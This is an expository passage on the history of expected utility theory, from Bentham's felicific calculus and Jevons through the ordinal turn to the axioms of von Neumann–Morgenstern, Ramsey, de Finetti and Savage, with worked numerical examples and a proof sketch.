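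To judge an act, Bentham starts with one of the people it affects most directly. He estimates the value of each pleasure and pain the act produces for that person, both immediate and later, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He does the same for everyone else affected and adds up the balances. If the total is positive, the act has a good tendency for the community.

Bentham gave no numerical example, so this one is invented. Suppose a town is deciding whether to hold a fair. Each visitor has an even chance of good weather, a pleasure of size 8, which counts as 4. Each also has a one-in-four chance of making a friend, worth 8, which counts as 2, and an even chance of a hangover, worth −6, which counts as −3. The balance is 3 for each visitor, or 300 for 100 visitors. Each of 40 neighbours is certain to lose a night's sleep, a pain of 5, which makes 200 in all. The fair has a good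 tendency, with a balance of 100, but with 70 such neighbours its tendency would be bad.

If the act may cause person *j* a feeling *k* of size *s* (negative for pains) with probability *p*, the whole calculation is

$$\text{tendency of the act}=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}p_{jk}\,s_{jk}$$

The inner sum is one person's expected utility, with utility measured as pleasure. The outer sum, which adds across people, has no counterpart in Bernoulli. It puts a visitor's pleasure and a neighbour's pain on the same scale. Most economists later refused to make such comparisons, although John Harsanyi defended a sum of this kind in the 1950s.

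Bentham asked people to keep this calculation in view, though he did not expect them to carry it out "previously to every moral judgment". He thought that the closer they came to it, the more exact their judgement would be. For most purposes, he thought it enough to know from experience how actions of a given kind tend to turn out. This is a fair reply to critics who call the calculation impractical, but someone who cannot do the full calculation will also find it hard to tell how close a short cut comes to it.

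He also claimed that people already reason this way when their own interests are clear. His best example is the price of an estate, which depends on how long the buyer will have it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. But Bentham admitted that nobody setting the price considers the intensity of the owner's pleasures, because that depends on what the owner does with the land. Intensity is also the hardest circumstance to measure.

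### A fortune of £1,000 and a stake of £500

In a short note on gambling in *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham argues that even when the chances are equal in money, they are always unfavourable in happiness. He imagines having £1,000 and staking £500. If he loses, his fortune shrinks by "one half", and if he wins, it grows by only "one third".

Bentham gets the second fraction, a third, by dividing the £500 gain by the enlarged fortune of £1,500, whereas he divides the £500 loss by the original £1,000. The third looks like a slip because £500 is half of the original fortune in either case. But both times he divides by whichever fortune is larger, the one before the bet or the one after. Dividing by the smaller would have given a loss of one and a gain of a half. Bernoulli's logarithm requires no such choice, because the change in utility depends only on the ratio between the two fortunes.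 On that measure, the loss lowers utility by ln 2, or 0.69, and the win raises it by ln 1.5, or 0.41.

The bet is ten times the size of Bernoulli's, in which a player with 100 ducats staked 50. With logarithmic utility, it is as good as having £866 for certain. Accepting it is therefore as bad for the player as giving away £134, or only £67 with Cramer's square root.

Bentham then raises the stake to the whole £1,000. Winning would not double his happiness, he writes, but losing would destroy it. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, no prize can make up for a chance of being left with nothing, while if it is the square root, the bet is as good as having £500 for certain. Bentham did not commit himself to either curve. A fair bet is a bad one for anybody to whom each further pound brings less happiness than the last, and he was sure that this was the usual case. He guessed that a prince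 as rich as a thousand labourers together might be five or ten times as happy as one of them.

It is not clear whether Bentham knew Bernoulli's paper. The note does not mention it, and Bentham credited Hume, Helvétius and Beccaria with leading him to utility. He could have reached the conclusion by himself, since it takes little mathematics. The fractions may not be his own either. Quinn (2013), in *Bentham on Mensuration*, warns that Bentham did not, strictly speaking, write the *Civil Code* in its published form. The English text dates from 1843, and its editor worked partly from Bentham's manuscripts and partly from a French version by Bentham's translator, Étienne Dumont.

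Bernoulli used this observation to price insurance, while Bentham used it to argue for equality, since a pound adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's. Bentham weighed this against the pain of losing what one expected to keep. He thought that losing a quarter of a fortune probably takes away more happiness than doubling it would add. Logarithmic utility implies the reverse, with a loss of 0.29 against a gain of 0.69. If Bentham was right, happiness depends on how a fortune has changed as well as on its size, so no curve that assigns a single utility to each level of wealth can be correct.

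Felt pleasure also includes hope. In an essay on lotteries that Quinn quotes, Bentham compares the long pleasure of hoping to win with the brief regret of losing. He cannot believe that the regret outweighs the hope, even in the most melancholy people. By this reasoning, a ticket might be worth buying despite poor odds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that gambling is always unfavourable to happiness. Bernoulli's calculation includes only the fortunes a player may end up with and omits the enjoyment of waiting for the draw.

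### Bentham's doubts about measurement

In the same essay, Bentham admitted that it is difficult to equate a pleasure valued mainly for its intensity with one valued mainly for its duration. He went further in a manuscript on punishment, writing that money is "divisible into parts capable of being numbered" but pleasure and pain are not. If so, the figures in the example of the fair do not represent countable quantities.

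Bentham's substitute was money, which he called the "direct and proper measure" of the pleasure people get from receiving it, and the only available measure of other pleasures. To compare a prison term with a fine, for example, he proposed using the offender's average daily earnings. He knew that money measured pleasure badly, because ten pounds gives less pleasure to a rich person than to a poor one. He also doubted whether any sum could measure some injuries, such as damage to a person's honour.

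People also differ in how much they feel. Bentham called these differences inscrutable and set them aside, because he could not otherwise state a general rule about wealth and happiness. A legislator can perhaps accept such a rule, since laws must treat people in broad classes, but it is less useful to a person deciding whether to take a particular bet.

Quinn argues that Bentham remained committed to calculation despite these doubts, because Bentham thought that giving it up meant giving up reason. The doubts do weaken the claim that the calculation is exact. We can often tell that a law will do more good than harm without a unit of pleasure, but in close cases the answer depends on numbers that nobody has.

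### Jevons and the economists of pleasure

Economists took up utility in earnest in the 1870s, with the Englishman William Stanley Jevons among the leaders. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he based economics on "a calculus of pleasure and pain" and took his account of their size from Bentham. He kept intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and left fecundity, purity and extent to moral philosophy. If we plot a feeling's intensity over time, its quantity is the area under the curve.

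Jevons was mainly interested in how much utility a little more of something adds. A quart of water a day keeps a person alive, and a few gallons are useful for cooking and washing. Beyond that, more water is worth hardly anything and may even be a nuisance. His contemporary Alfred Marshall gave this idea its usual English name, marginal utility. *Marginal Utility and New Saint Petersburg Paradoxes* (Taylor, 2024) quotes Marshall's 1890 definition, which says that the marginal utility of a thing is the utility of the part that a buyer is only just willing to buy. Marginal utility falls as the buyer's stock grows. As Lengwiler notes, this principle is older than the economists known for it, and Bernoulli had applied it to money in 1738.

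Jevons also stated the rule of expected utility. If a day of pleasure has a one-in-ten chance of happening, he wrote, he should anticipate it a tenth as strongly as if it were certain. In general, he should multiply the quantity of each future feeling by its probability. Yet on the same page he values an even chance of £100 at £50, because somebody who bought many such chances at that price would almost certainly break even. Here he uses the old rule of expected payoffs, with its old appeal to the long run. That rule conflicts with his own principle that further amounts are worth less. To a person with £1,000 and logarithmic utility, the chance is worth a little under £49. Taylor maintains that Jevons never read Bernoulli's paper, which was in Latin, and nothing in this passage suggests that he had.

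Jevons was both more hopeful than Bentham about measurement and more careful. He doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, but pointed out that physicists cannot observe gravity directly either and infer it from the swing of a pendulum. He wrote that in economics "the will is our pendulum", and that market prices record its movements. For example, a shopper who buys three loaves but not a fourth shows that the fourth would please her less than the money it costs.

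This method works only for pleasures of nearly equal size, as Jevons recognised. He conceded that people can hardly ever tell how many times greater one pleasure is than another, but explained that his theory of exchange rarely needed such a comparison. Decisions about risk do need it, because a one-in-ten chance of a large pleasure is better than a certain small one only if the large pleasure is more than ten times as great. Jevons's rule for uncertain events therefore relied on a comparison that he thought people could rarely make.

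Inferring pleasures from choices raised a further problem. Jevons quoted with approval the psychologist Alexander Bain, who had called it "an identical proposition" that the greater of two pleasures determines what a person does, since only the action reveals which was greater. But if choices are the only evidence of which pleasure is greater, the theory that people choose the greater pleasure cannot turn out false, and the word "pleasure" adds nothing to a list of what they chose.

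Jevons saw no way to compare feelings in different minds. One person might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, he wrote, and nobody would ever know. Without such comparisons, Bentham's method of adding up pleasure across people could not work. Edgeworth (1881) kept more of Bentham's calculation. In *Mathematical Psychics*, he argued that mathematics could deal with greater and lesser pleasures even without exact figures, and he imagined an instrument that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment.

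According to Moscati, most economists between the 1870s and the 1910s accepted expected utility, with some reservations. It fitted their existing belief that utility is a quantity of pleasure. If it is, it makes sense to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

### The ordinal turn

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto began to build a theory of demand based only on how each person ranks the goods she might have, so economists would not need to measure pleasure. In the 1930s the British economists John Hicks and Roy Allen worked this theory out in full. Historians call the change the ordinal turn.

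A shopping example shows why the ranking is enough. Suppose a woman has 12 shillings to spend on loaves at one shilling and bottles of wine at two, and that her utility is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of bottles. Her best purchase is six loaves and three bottles, which gives a utility of 18. The same basket is still the best if we replace every utility by its square, which makes it 324, or by its logarithm, which makes it 2.89. This holds at any other prices too, so we could not learn from her purchases which set of numbers is the true one. Pareto's followers concluded that economists did not need a true set.

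A shopper's rankings also do not show whether her marginal utility diminishes. If her utility is the logarithm of the product, each further loaf adds less than the one before. If it is the product itself, each adds the same amount, and if it is the square of the product, each adds more. All three functions rank her options in the same order. An economist who allows only rankings therefore cannot explain insurance, as Bernoulli did, or condemn gambling, as Bentham did, by pointing out that an extra pound gives less pleasure to someone who already has many.

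Averages lose their meaning for the same reason. As the umbrella example showed, two sets of utilities with the same ranking can favour opposite choices under risk. The ordinal theory treats both sets as equally correct, so it cannot be used to choose between gambles. Expected utility seemed to depend on the part of the old psychology that economists had been glad to discard.

*Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) describes the result as the removal, "seemingly once and for all", of the troublesome notion of utility and of the link between economics and utilitarianism. By the early 1940s, few economists supported expected utility. Samuelson was at first a severe critic of the theory (Moscati, 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*), and was still writing papers on the question in 1950.

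The argument against measurable utility was weaker than its success suggests. Economists proved that they could explain purchases without knowing the size of the gaps between utilities, but choices under risk are better evidence of those gaps than purchases of bread and wine. Bernoulli's merchant, who pays 800 rubles to avoid an expected loss of 500, reveals something about how he compares large losses with small ones that no choice between certain baskets of goods could reveal. The ordinal theory also allows a person to rank lotteries as she ranks baskets, and von Neumann and Morgenstern began from such a ranking.

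## Utility as a summary of preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical utilities for their theory of games. In many games a player does best by acting at random, like a penalty taker who varies the side she shoots to so that the goalkeeper cannot guess it. She is then choosing among lotteries, and to compare them she needs utilities that she can average. Economists had recently given up such numbers, but *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) brought them back on a new basis, and its second edition (1947) added a proof.

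Bernoulli and Bentham started from how good each outcome is for a person and worked out which option she should choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started instead from her preferences between lotteries. They proved that if these preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, she ranks lotteries as if she had given each outcome a number and compared the lotteries' probability-weighted averages. Decision theorists call this result a representation theorem. Her preferences therefore determine which outcomes have more utility, whereas Bentham explained her preferences by the pleasure she expected.

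### The four axioms

*L* ≿ *M* means that a person finds lottery *L* at least as good as lottery *M*, *L* ≻ *M* means that she finds *L* better, and *L* ∼ *M* means that she finds the two equally good. The mixture *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* gives her *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise.

The prizes can be anything, including further lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a 40 per cent chance of a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an even gamble between a million dollars and death. The theory treats this as a single lottery with probabilities of 0.4 for the banana, 0.3 for the million and 0.3 for death. It therefore cannot account for a person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw, or gambling for its own sake, as von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged.

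Completeness is the axiom that of any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other:

$$L\succsim M\quad\text{or}\quad M\succsim L$$

Someone offered either a week by the sea or a raffle ticket for a car must prefer one or find them equally good. She cannot say that they are too different to compare.

Transitivity links three lotteries:

$$\text{if } L\succsim M \text{ and } M\succsim N,\ \text{then } L\succsim N$$

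If a person likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, she must like tea at least as much as juice. Someone whose preferences form a cycle may be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to her but together are certain to leave her worse off.

Continuity requires that anything ranked between two others is as good as some gamble between them:

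$$\text{if } L\succ M\succ N,\ \text{then } M\sim pL+(1-p)N\ \text{ for some } p \text{ with } 0<p<1$$

Suppose a commuter can take a slow train she is sure to catch, or run for the express and wait an hour if she misses it. She would run if she were certain to catch the express, and take the slow train if she were certain to miss it. The axiom implies that at some probability of catching the express, the two plans are equally good to her. Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for any sum of money violates this axiom.

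Independence concerns two lotteries mixed with the same third one, in the same proportion. The mixing must not change which is preferred:

$$L\succsim M\ \text{ if and only if }\ pL+(1-p)N\succsim pM+(1-p)N,\quad 0<p\le 1$$

A dinner guest prefers fish to pasta. The host will toss a coin and serve everybody soup if it lands heads, or what they ordered if it lands tails. The guest should still order fish, because the chance of soup is the same whatever she orders.

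In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) consider independence the most important innovation among the axioms. They also warn that the theorem requires a person to have preferences over every possible lottery, which can be a "heroic" assumption.

### The proof

If there are finitely many outcomes and the person does not find them all equally good, we can derive the utilities from her preferences.

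1. By completeness and transitivity, she can rank the outcomes. Call a best one *B* and a worst one *W*, and set *u*(*B*) = 1 and *u*(*W*) = 0.

2. Of two gambles between *B* and *W*, she prefers the one with the higher chance of *B*. Compare a 70 per cent chance of *B* with a 50 per cent chance. Both gambles bring *B* with a probability of at least 0.5 and *W* with a probability of at least 0.3. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which brings *B* in one gamble and *W* in the other. She prefers *B* to *W*, so by independence she prefers the 70 per cent gamble.

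3. Take any outcome *x* ranked between *B* and *W*. By continuity, some gamble between *B* and *W* is exactly as good as *x*. Only one probability of *B* can make it so, because a higher one would make the gamble better and a lower one worse. Call this probability *u*(*x*). An outcome that is as good as *B* gets 1, and one that is as bad as *W* gets 0.

4. Now take any lottery, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. Replace *x*₁ with the gamble between *B* and *W* that is exactly as good. By independence, the new lottery is as good as the old one. Do the same for every other outcome, until the lottery can end only in *B* or *W*.

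5. Add up the chances of *B*. The replacement for *x*₁ comes up with probability *p*₁ and then brings *B* with probability *u*(*x*₁), and likewise for the others, so the total chance of *B* is

$$p_1u(x_1)+p_2u(x_2)+\dots+p_nu(x_n)$$

This is the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery is therefore as good as a gamble between *B* and *W* in which the chance of *B* equals the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers higher chances of *B*, she prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

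Bernoulli kept the averaging from the older rule without arguing for it. In this proof, averaging follows from the arithmetic of probabilities, because expected utility on this scale is the probability of getting the best outcome in an equivalent gamble. The proof does not rely on a long run of gambles, so it also covers choices a person makes only once.

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four axioms. For instance, mixing *L* and *M* with the same *N* multiplies both expected utilities by *p* and adds the same amount to each, so the larger one stays larger.

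### Measuring one person's utilities

An experimenter can follow the same steps to measure utility. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives an example with 500, 600 and 1,000 dollars. The experimenter sets the utility of 500 dollars at 0 and that of 1,000 dollars at 1, then offers a woman either 600 dollars for certain or a gamble that pays 500 or 1,000 dollars. The experimenter varies the odds until the woman finds both options equally good. If this happens when the chance of 1,000 dollars is 0.6, her utility for 600 dollars is 0.6.

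That one answer is enough to predict her choice between any two lotteries over the three sums. Suppose lottery A pays 600 or 500 dollars with equal chances, while lottery B pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.25 and 500 otherwise. A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, and B has 0.25. She should choose A, although its expected value is only 550 dollars and B's is 625. To her, 600 dollars is as good as a 60 per cent chance of 1,000, so an even chance of 600 is as good as a 30 per cent chance of 1,000, which is better than the 25 per cent chance B offers.

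Another answer extends the scale upwards. Suppose she finds 1,000 dollars for certain as good as a 0.2 chance of 10,000 dollars, with 500 otherwise. Then 0.2 × *u*(10,000) must equal 1, so 10,000 dollars has a utility of 5. A 0.12 chance of 10,000, with 500 otherwise, should then be exactly as good to her as a sure 600, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, the utility of 600 dollars. If she disagrees, no utility function fits all her answers. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1948 that such predictions make the theory testable.

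Their friend Frederick Mosteller, also a statistician, ran such a test at Harvard in 1949 with Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology. Ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen accepted or refused bets that they could beat a given poker hand by rolling five dice. If they accepted, they lost five cents if they failed and won a stated sum if they succeeded. The experimenters set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing five cents at −1. If a participant is indifferent between accepting and refusing a bet with a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize must have a utility of 2, because ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.

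Participants did not always respond to the same bet in the same way, so Mosteller and Nogee counted a participant as indifferent to a bet when he accepted it about half the time. They concluded that utility could be measured and that their results supported the theory. This inconsistency is a problem for the theory, though, because the axioms assume fixed preferences. Moscati adds that psychologists of the period had found that people distort even simple probabilities. If a participant does this, his measured utilities depend on how he misjudges the odds as well as how he values the money.

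### What the numbers mean

The 0 and the 1 in the three-sum example were free choices, since stretching and shifting all the utilities changes no decision. There is no other freedom in the scale. Suppose the averages of some other function *v* also rank all lotteries as she does. An outcome *x* is as good to her as the gamble that brings *B* with probability *u*(*x*), so *v* must give both the same value:

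$$v(x)=u(x)\,v(B)+(1-u(x))\,v(W)=v(W)+\big[v(B)-v(W)\big]\,u(x)$$

Thus *v* is *u* multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the relative sizes of the gaps stay fixed. On every scale that fits the woman's choices, the step from 500 to 600 dollars is one and a half times as large as the step from 600 to 1,000. She will therefore give up a sure 600 dollars for a gamble between 500 and 1,000 only if the odds of winning the 1,000 are at least 3 to 2.

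The numbers are cardinal only because we choose to average them. Squaring the expected utilities of A and B, 0.3 and 0.25, gives 0.09 and 0.0625, which still puts A first. But squaring the utilities of the three sums before averaging would change the gaps between them and put B first. The economist William Baumol, quoted in HET Website's *The Early Debates*, called this a "cardinal utility which is ordinal".

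The theorem does not imply that anyone calculates utilities. A gambler who always picks the bet with the highest geometric mean of possible fortunes ranks bets just as a person with logarithmic utility does, but she may never have heard of utility. Utilities do not measure pleasure either. If a mother would rather her daughter had the last concert ticket, that outcome has more utility for the mother, even if she would have enjoyed the concert more than her daughter will.

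Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the utility numbers exist if a person's preferences meet the axioms. They did not prove that anyone's preferences do, and Schmeidler and Wakker report that experiments have found violations of most of the axioms.

People who use the theorem to argue that everyone ought to maximise expected utility therefore need more premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two: that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, and that anyone who can be described as maximising expected utility really does maximise it. Several philosophers reject the second, because the same preferences also fit other descriptions, including some in which the person does not maximise expected utility. A defender can reply that having certain utilities just means having the corresponding preferences, but then it is hard to see how the utilities could explain the preferences.

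### Bernoulli's utility or a new one

Economists argued about whether the new numbers measure how strongly a person wants things, as Bernoulli's were meant to. Because the formula is the same, von Neumann and Morgenstern seemed to have found a way to measure what Bernoulli could only assume. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, hoped that choices between gambles would reveal the marginal utility that economists had failed to find in household budgets and prices. The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* takes the opposite view, that this utility is cardinal only for lotteries.

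Suppose Anna and Ben both find an even chance of 100 euros or nothing exactly as good as 25 euros for certain. Anna doesn't particularly dislike risk, but each extra euro matters less to her, and the first 25 matter as much as the next 75. Every euro matters equally to Ben, but he dislikes taking chances. If an experimenter assigns a utility of 0 to receiving nothing and 1 to receiving 100 euros, 25 euros has a utility of ½ for both of them. Anna's ½ is utility in Bernoulli's sense. Ben wants 25 euros a quarter as much as he wants 100, so his ½ combines his desire for money with his dislike of risk.

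Those who believe that the two utilities are the same can reply that Ben is unreasonable, and that a sensible person, like Anna, weighs the strength of each desire by its probability and has no further attitude to risk. Bernoulli assumed this without an argument, and it does not follow from the four axioms, because Ben's choices can satisfy them all.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern claimed less, writing that they had practically defined utility as whatever can legitimately be averaged. Moscati likewise treats expected utility theory as an "as-if" model, which can describe choices without describing anything in the chooser's mind. This reading is enough to predict Ben's next gamble, but not to support Bentham's argument that a pound matters more to the poor than to the rich. That argument depends on how much people gain from money, and their gambles may reflect something else as well.

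### Samuelson's change of mind

The theory's early supporters included Friedman and Savage at the University of Chicago and the economist Jacob Marschak. Samuelson still opposed it. According to Moscati, he wrote three papers attacking the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950. Cunningham (2017) explains in *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, a summary of Moscati's research, that Samuelson regarded the formula as a simple approximation with no special claim to be rational. He also found it ridiculous that Friedman and Savage used a utility curve that first flattens and then steepens to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. He remarked that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

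Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms did not include independence. Fishburn and Wakker explain why in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern grouped equally good lotteries into classes and wrote about mixing the classes. This assumed that it made no difference which member of a class went into the mixture, which is already a form of independence.

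Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared combining lotteries to adding masses. If we replace one of two objects on a scale with another of the same mass, the total stays the same. Experience has confirmed this for masses, but for lotteries it is an assumption about what people prefer. Marschak and the mathematician John Nash stated this assumption as an explicit axiom in 1950, and in 1952 the French economist Edmond Malinvaud explained where von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it implicitly.

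Marschak pointed the axiom out to Samuelson, who knew a similar condition from the theory of consumer choice. As Wakker explains in *Elucidation that Samuelson (1940) was the first to write an independence/separability type condition*, Samuelson's Harvard thesis dealt with a consumer whose willingness to trade one good for another never depends on what other goods she has. The utility of her basket is then the sum of separate utilities, one for each good. Real shoppers often break this condition, since a left shoe is worth more to somebody who has the right one, so it was fair to ask why preferences over lotteries should satisfy a similar one.

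Samuelson, Savage, Friedman and Marschak debated the independence axiom in letters between May and September 1950. Friedman and Savage had claimed in 1948 that a weaker condition was enough for expected utility, roughly that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Samuelson convinced Savage that expected utility needs the full independence axiom, and Savage convinced Samuelson that the axiom is reasonable.

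Accounts differ on how he did it. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Savage first used an argument about bookmaking, in which a person who violates the axiom accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Cunningham credits a sentence in one of Savage's letters. If action I never has a better consequence than action II, and II has a better one in some possible event, Savage wrote, "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". For the dinner guest, ordering fish is action II and ordering pasta is action I, because on heads she gets soup whatever she orders, and on tails she gets something better if she ordered fish.

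That summer Samuelson found an argument that he thought more convincing. He had been thinking about the words "mutually exclusive", which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used to describe the alternatives in a lottery. A left shoe makes a right shoe more valuable because the owner has both at once, but a lottery never delivers two of its outcomes together. The guest will eat soup or fish but not both, so the soup cannot make the fish better or worse, and it gives her no reason to order pasta instead. Samuelson put this argument to other economists in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). He later credited Savage's influence in a postscript to a reprint of his earlier paper *Probability and the Attempts to Measure Utility* (1950).

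The argument shows that the shopper's reason for breaking the condition does not apply to lotteries. People may still have other reasons to break it, because they may care about what might have happened as well as what did. Somebody who was almost certain to win a fortune may be more upset to get nothing than somebody who had little chance of winning.

By 1952 Samuelson firmly supported the theory. That May he spoke about the independence axiom at a conference in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais presented choices in which many people violate it. Savage presented his own version of the axiom there, the sure-thing principle, and in 1954 he used it in a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences.

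## Probability as degree of belief, and choices with unknown odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries with given probabilities, but most choices come without them. A farmer who leaves her barn uninsured may think a fire unlikely, or she may not much mind losing the barn. An observer cannot tell which from this choice alone, because it depends on both her belief about the risk and the value she places on the barn. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how to separate beliefs from values using a series of choices.

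### Ramsey's even chance

Ramsey began with a proposition that the person does not care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". An example might be that the next taxi has an odd number on its plate. Suppose she would rather win a holiday than a bicycle. One offer gives her the holiday if the number is odd and the bicycle if it is even, and the other swaps the prizes. If she finds the two offers equally good, she believes the proposition to degree one half.

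The derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out, is short. Let *P* be her degree of belief that the number is odd, and let *h* and *b* be the utilities of the holiday and the bicycle. The offers are equally good when

$$P\,h+(1-P)\,b=P\,b+(1-P)\,h\qquad\text{or}\qquad(2P-1)(h-b)=0$$

Since *h* and *b* differ, *P* must be ½. The argument would fail for a proposition such as "it will rain next week", because rain would spoil the holiday, so *h* would not have the same value on both sides.

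Once we have one even chance, we can use it to measure how much she values other prizes. We set the utility of the bicycle at 0 and that of the holiday at 1. Any prize that she finds as good as an even chance of the two has a utility of ½. A prize as good as an even chance of that one and the holiday has a utility of ¾, and we can keep halving the gaps until the scale is as fine as we like.

The values then give us her other beliefs. Suppose a watch has a utility of 0.3, and she finds it exactly as good as an offer of the holiday if the government falls this year and the bicycle if it does not. Her degree of belief that the government will fall is 0.3. In general, if she is indifferent between a sure prize *s* and an offer of *g* if *q* is true and *w* otherwise, where *g* is better than *w*,

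$$P(q)=\frac{u(s)-u(w)}{u(g)-u(w)}$$

Von Neumann and Morgenstern later used known probabilities to measure utilities. Ramsey had found his one known probability in the person's own preferences.

Philosophers have often questioned whether any proposition is neutral in the way Ramsey needed. A deeper difficulty is that every step assumes that the person maximises expected utility. If she chooses by some other rule, the calculation still produces numbers, but they may have nothing to do with her beliefs. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of these numbers and treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. He died the next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that his theorem may have had less influence than Savage's because he had only sketched it.

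### De Finetti's betting prices

In *La prévision*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) defined probability more directly, through betting. If a ticket pays one euro when an event happens and nothing otherwise, a person's probability for the event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 30 cents, her probability is 0.3.

Some prices would let anyone make a certain profit from her. Suppose she prices tickets on the three possible results of a football match at 50 cents for a home win, 30 for a draw and 30 for an away win. A bookmaker sells her all three for €1.10. Exactly one of them will pay a euro, so she loses 10 cents whatever the result. If her prices had added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would have bought all three tickets from her, and she would again have lost 10 cents.

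Now suppose she lowers the price of the away win to 20 cents, so that the three prices add up to one euro, but prices a ticket on "no home win" at 40 cents. The bookmaker sells her the draw and the away win for 50 cents and buys "no home win" from her for 40. The payouts on the tickets cancel out whatever the result, so she loses 10 cents. To avoid such a loss, she must price "no home win" at the sum of the prices of the two results it covers, which is the addition rule of probability.

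If her prices obey the rules of probability, no combination of bets at those prices can lose her money in every case. By her own probabilities, each bet has an average gain of zero, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every case would have an average gain below zero.

De Finetti's condition, which he called coherence, rules out very little else. A fan who gives the worst team in the league a 99 per cent chance of winning is coherent as long as she gives it a 1 per cent chance of not winning. She will probably lose her money, but she isn't certain to. The argument also assumes that the stakes are small enough for each euro to matter equally, and that she will buy or sell at the same price. A cautious person might buy a ticket at 40 cents and sell it at 60, but do neither at prices in between. Nobody can use this gap to guarantee her a loss, but her prices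 don't determine a single probability.

De Finetti himself later came to doubt that betting was the obvious way to measure belief, and turned to another method. The person names a number *q* and pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. If her probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so she does best to state her true degree of belief. She no longer has to worry that the person on the other side of the bet knows something she doesn't.

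### Savage's acts, states and consequences

Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences between acts. In the second edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) illustrates the parts of a decision with an omelette. Somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
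| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Each column of the table is a state of the world, which describes everything relevant that the person is unsure about. Each entry is a consequence, which may be anything that can happen to her. Each row is an act, or mathematically, a function that assigns a consequence to every state. An event is a set of states.

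Suppose the utilities in Savage's table are 10 and 0 in the first row, 9 and 7 in the second, and 7 and 8 in the third. If *p* is the probability that the egg is good, the acts have expected utilities of 10*p*, 7 + 2*p* and 8 − *p*. The bowl is best when *p* is above 7/8, the saucer when it is between 1/3 and 7/8, and the bin when it is below 1/3. If a cook with these utilities reaches for a saucer, we learn that her *p* is between 1/3 and 7/8. Seeing her choose among other acts would narrow the range further.

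Savage drew his best-known axiom from the case of a businessman considering buying some property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle, and knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily.

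His formal version says that if two acts have the same consequences whenever some event happens, changing those shared consequences must not alter which act is preferred. It does not refer to what the businessman would do if he knew something. Suppose a traveller is choosing between tickets to Rome and Oslo, and a strike would cancel both trips. If she prefers Rome when both tickets would be fully refunded, she must also prefer Rome when neither would be refunded. The principle resembles independence, one of the four axioms for given probabilities, but it is stated in terms of events rather than probabilities.

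The other axioms make it possible to infer a person's beliefs from her choices. Savage defined one event as more probable than another for a person if she would rather stake a prize on it. This requires her ranking of acts to be complete and transitive, and her ranking of consequences to be the same in every state she considers possible. The event she prefers to stake a prize on must also not depend on the size of the prize. Otherwise she might stake ten euros on rain but a hundred on sunshine, and we could not tell which she thought more probable. Finally, she must prefer some acts to others, because if she were indifferent between them all, we could not infer her beliefs from her choices.

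These conditions yield only an ordering of events from less to more probable. To turn this ordering into numbers, Savage also required that the states can be divided as finely as we like, for example by tossing a coin repeatedly. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If someone thinks rain is more probable than any 300 of these sequences taken together, but less probable than any 301, their probability for rain is between about 0.293 and 0.294. As the number of tosses grows, the range narrows to a single number. Savage could then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain utilities. A last, technical axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

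Savage mainly wanted the axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency". He admitted that he could not refute someone who said the axioms offended her taste. He could only report that whenever he noticed that his preferences were circular, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found that he no longer held one of them.

### When the value of a consequence depends on the state

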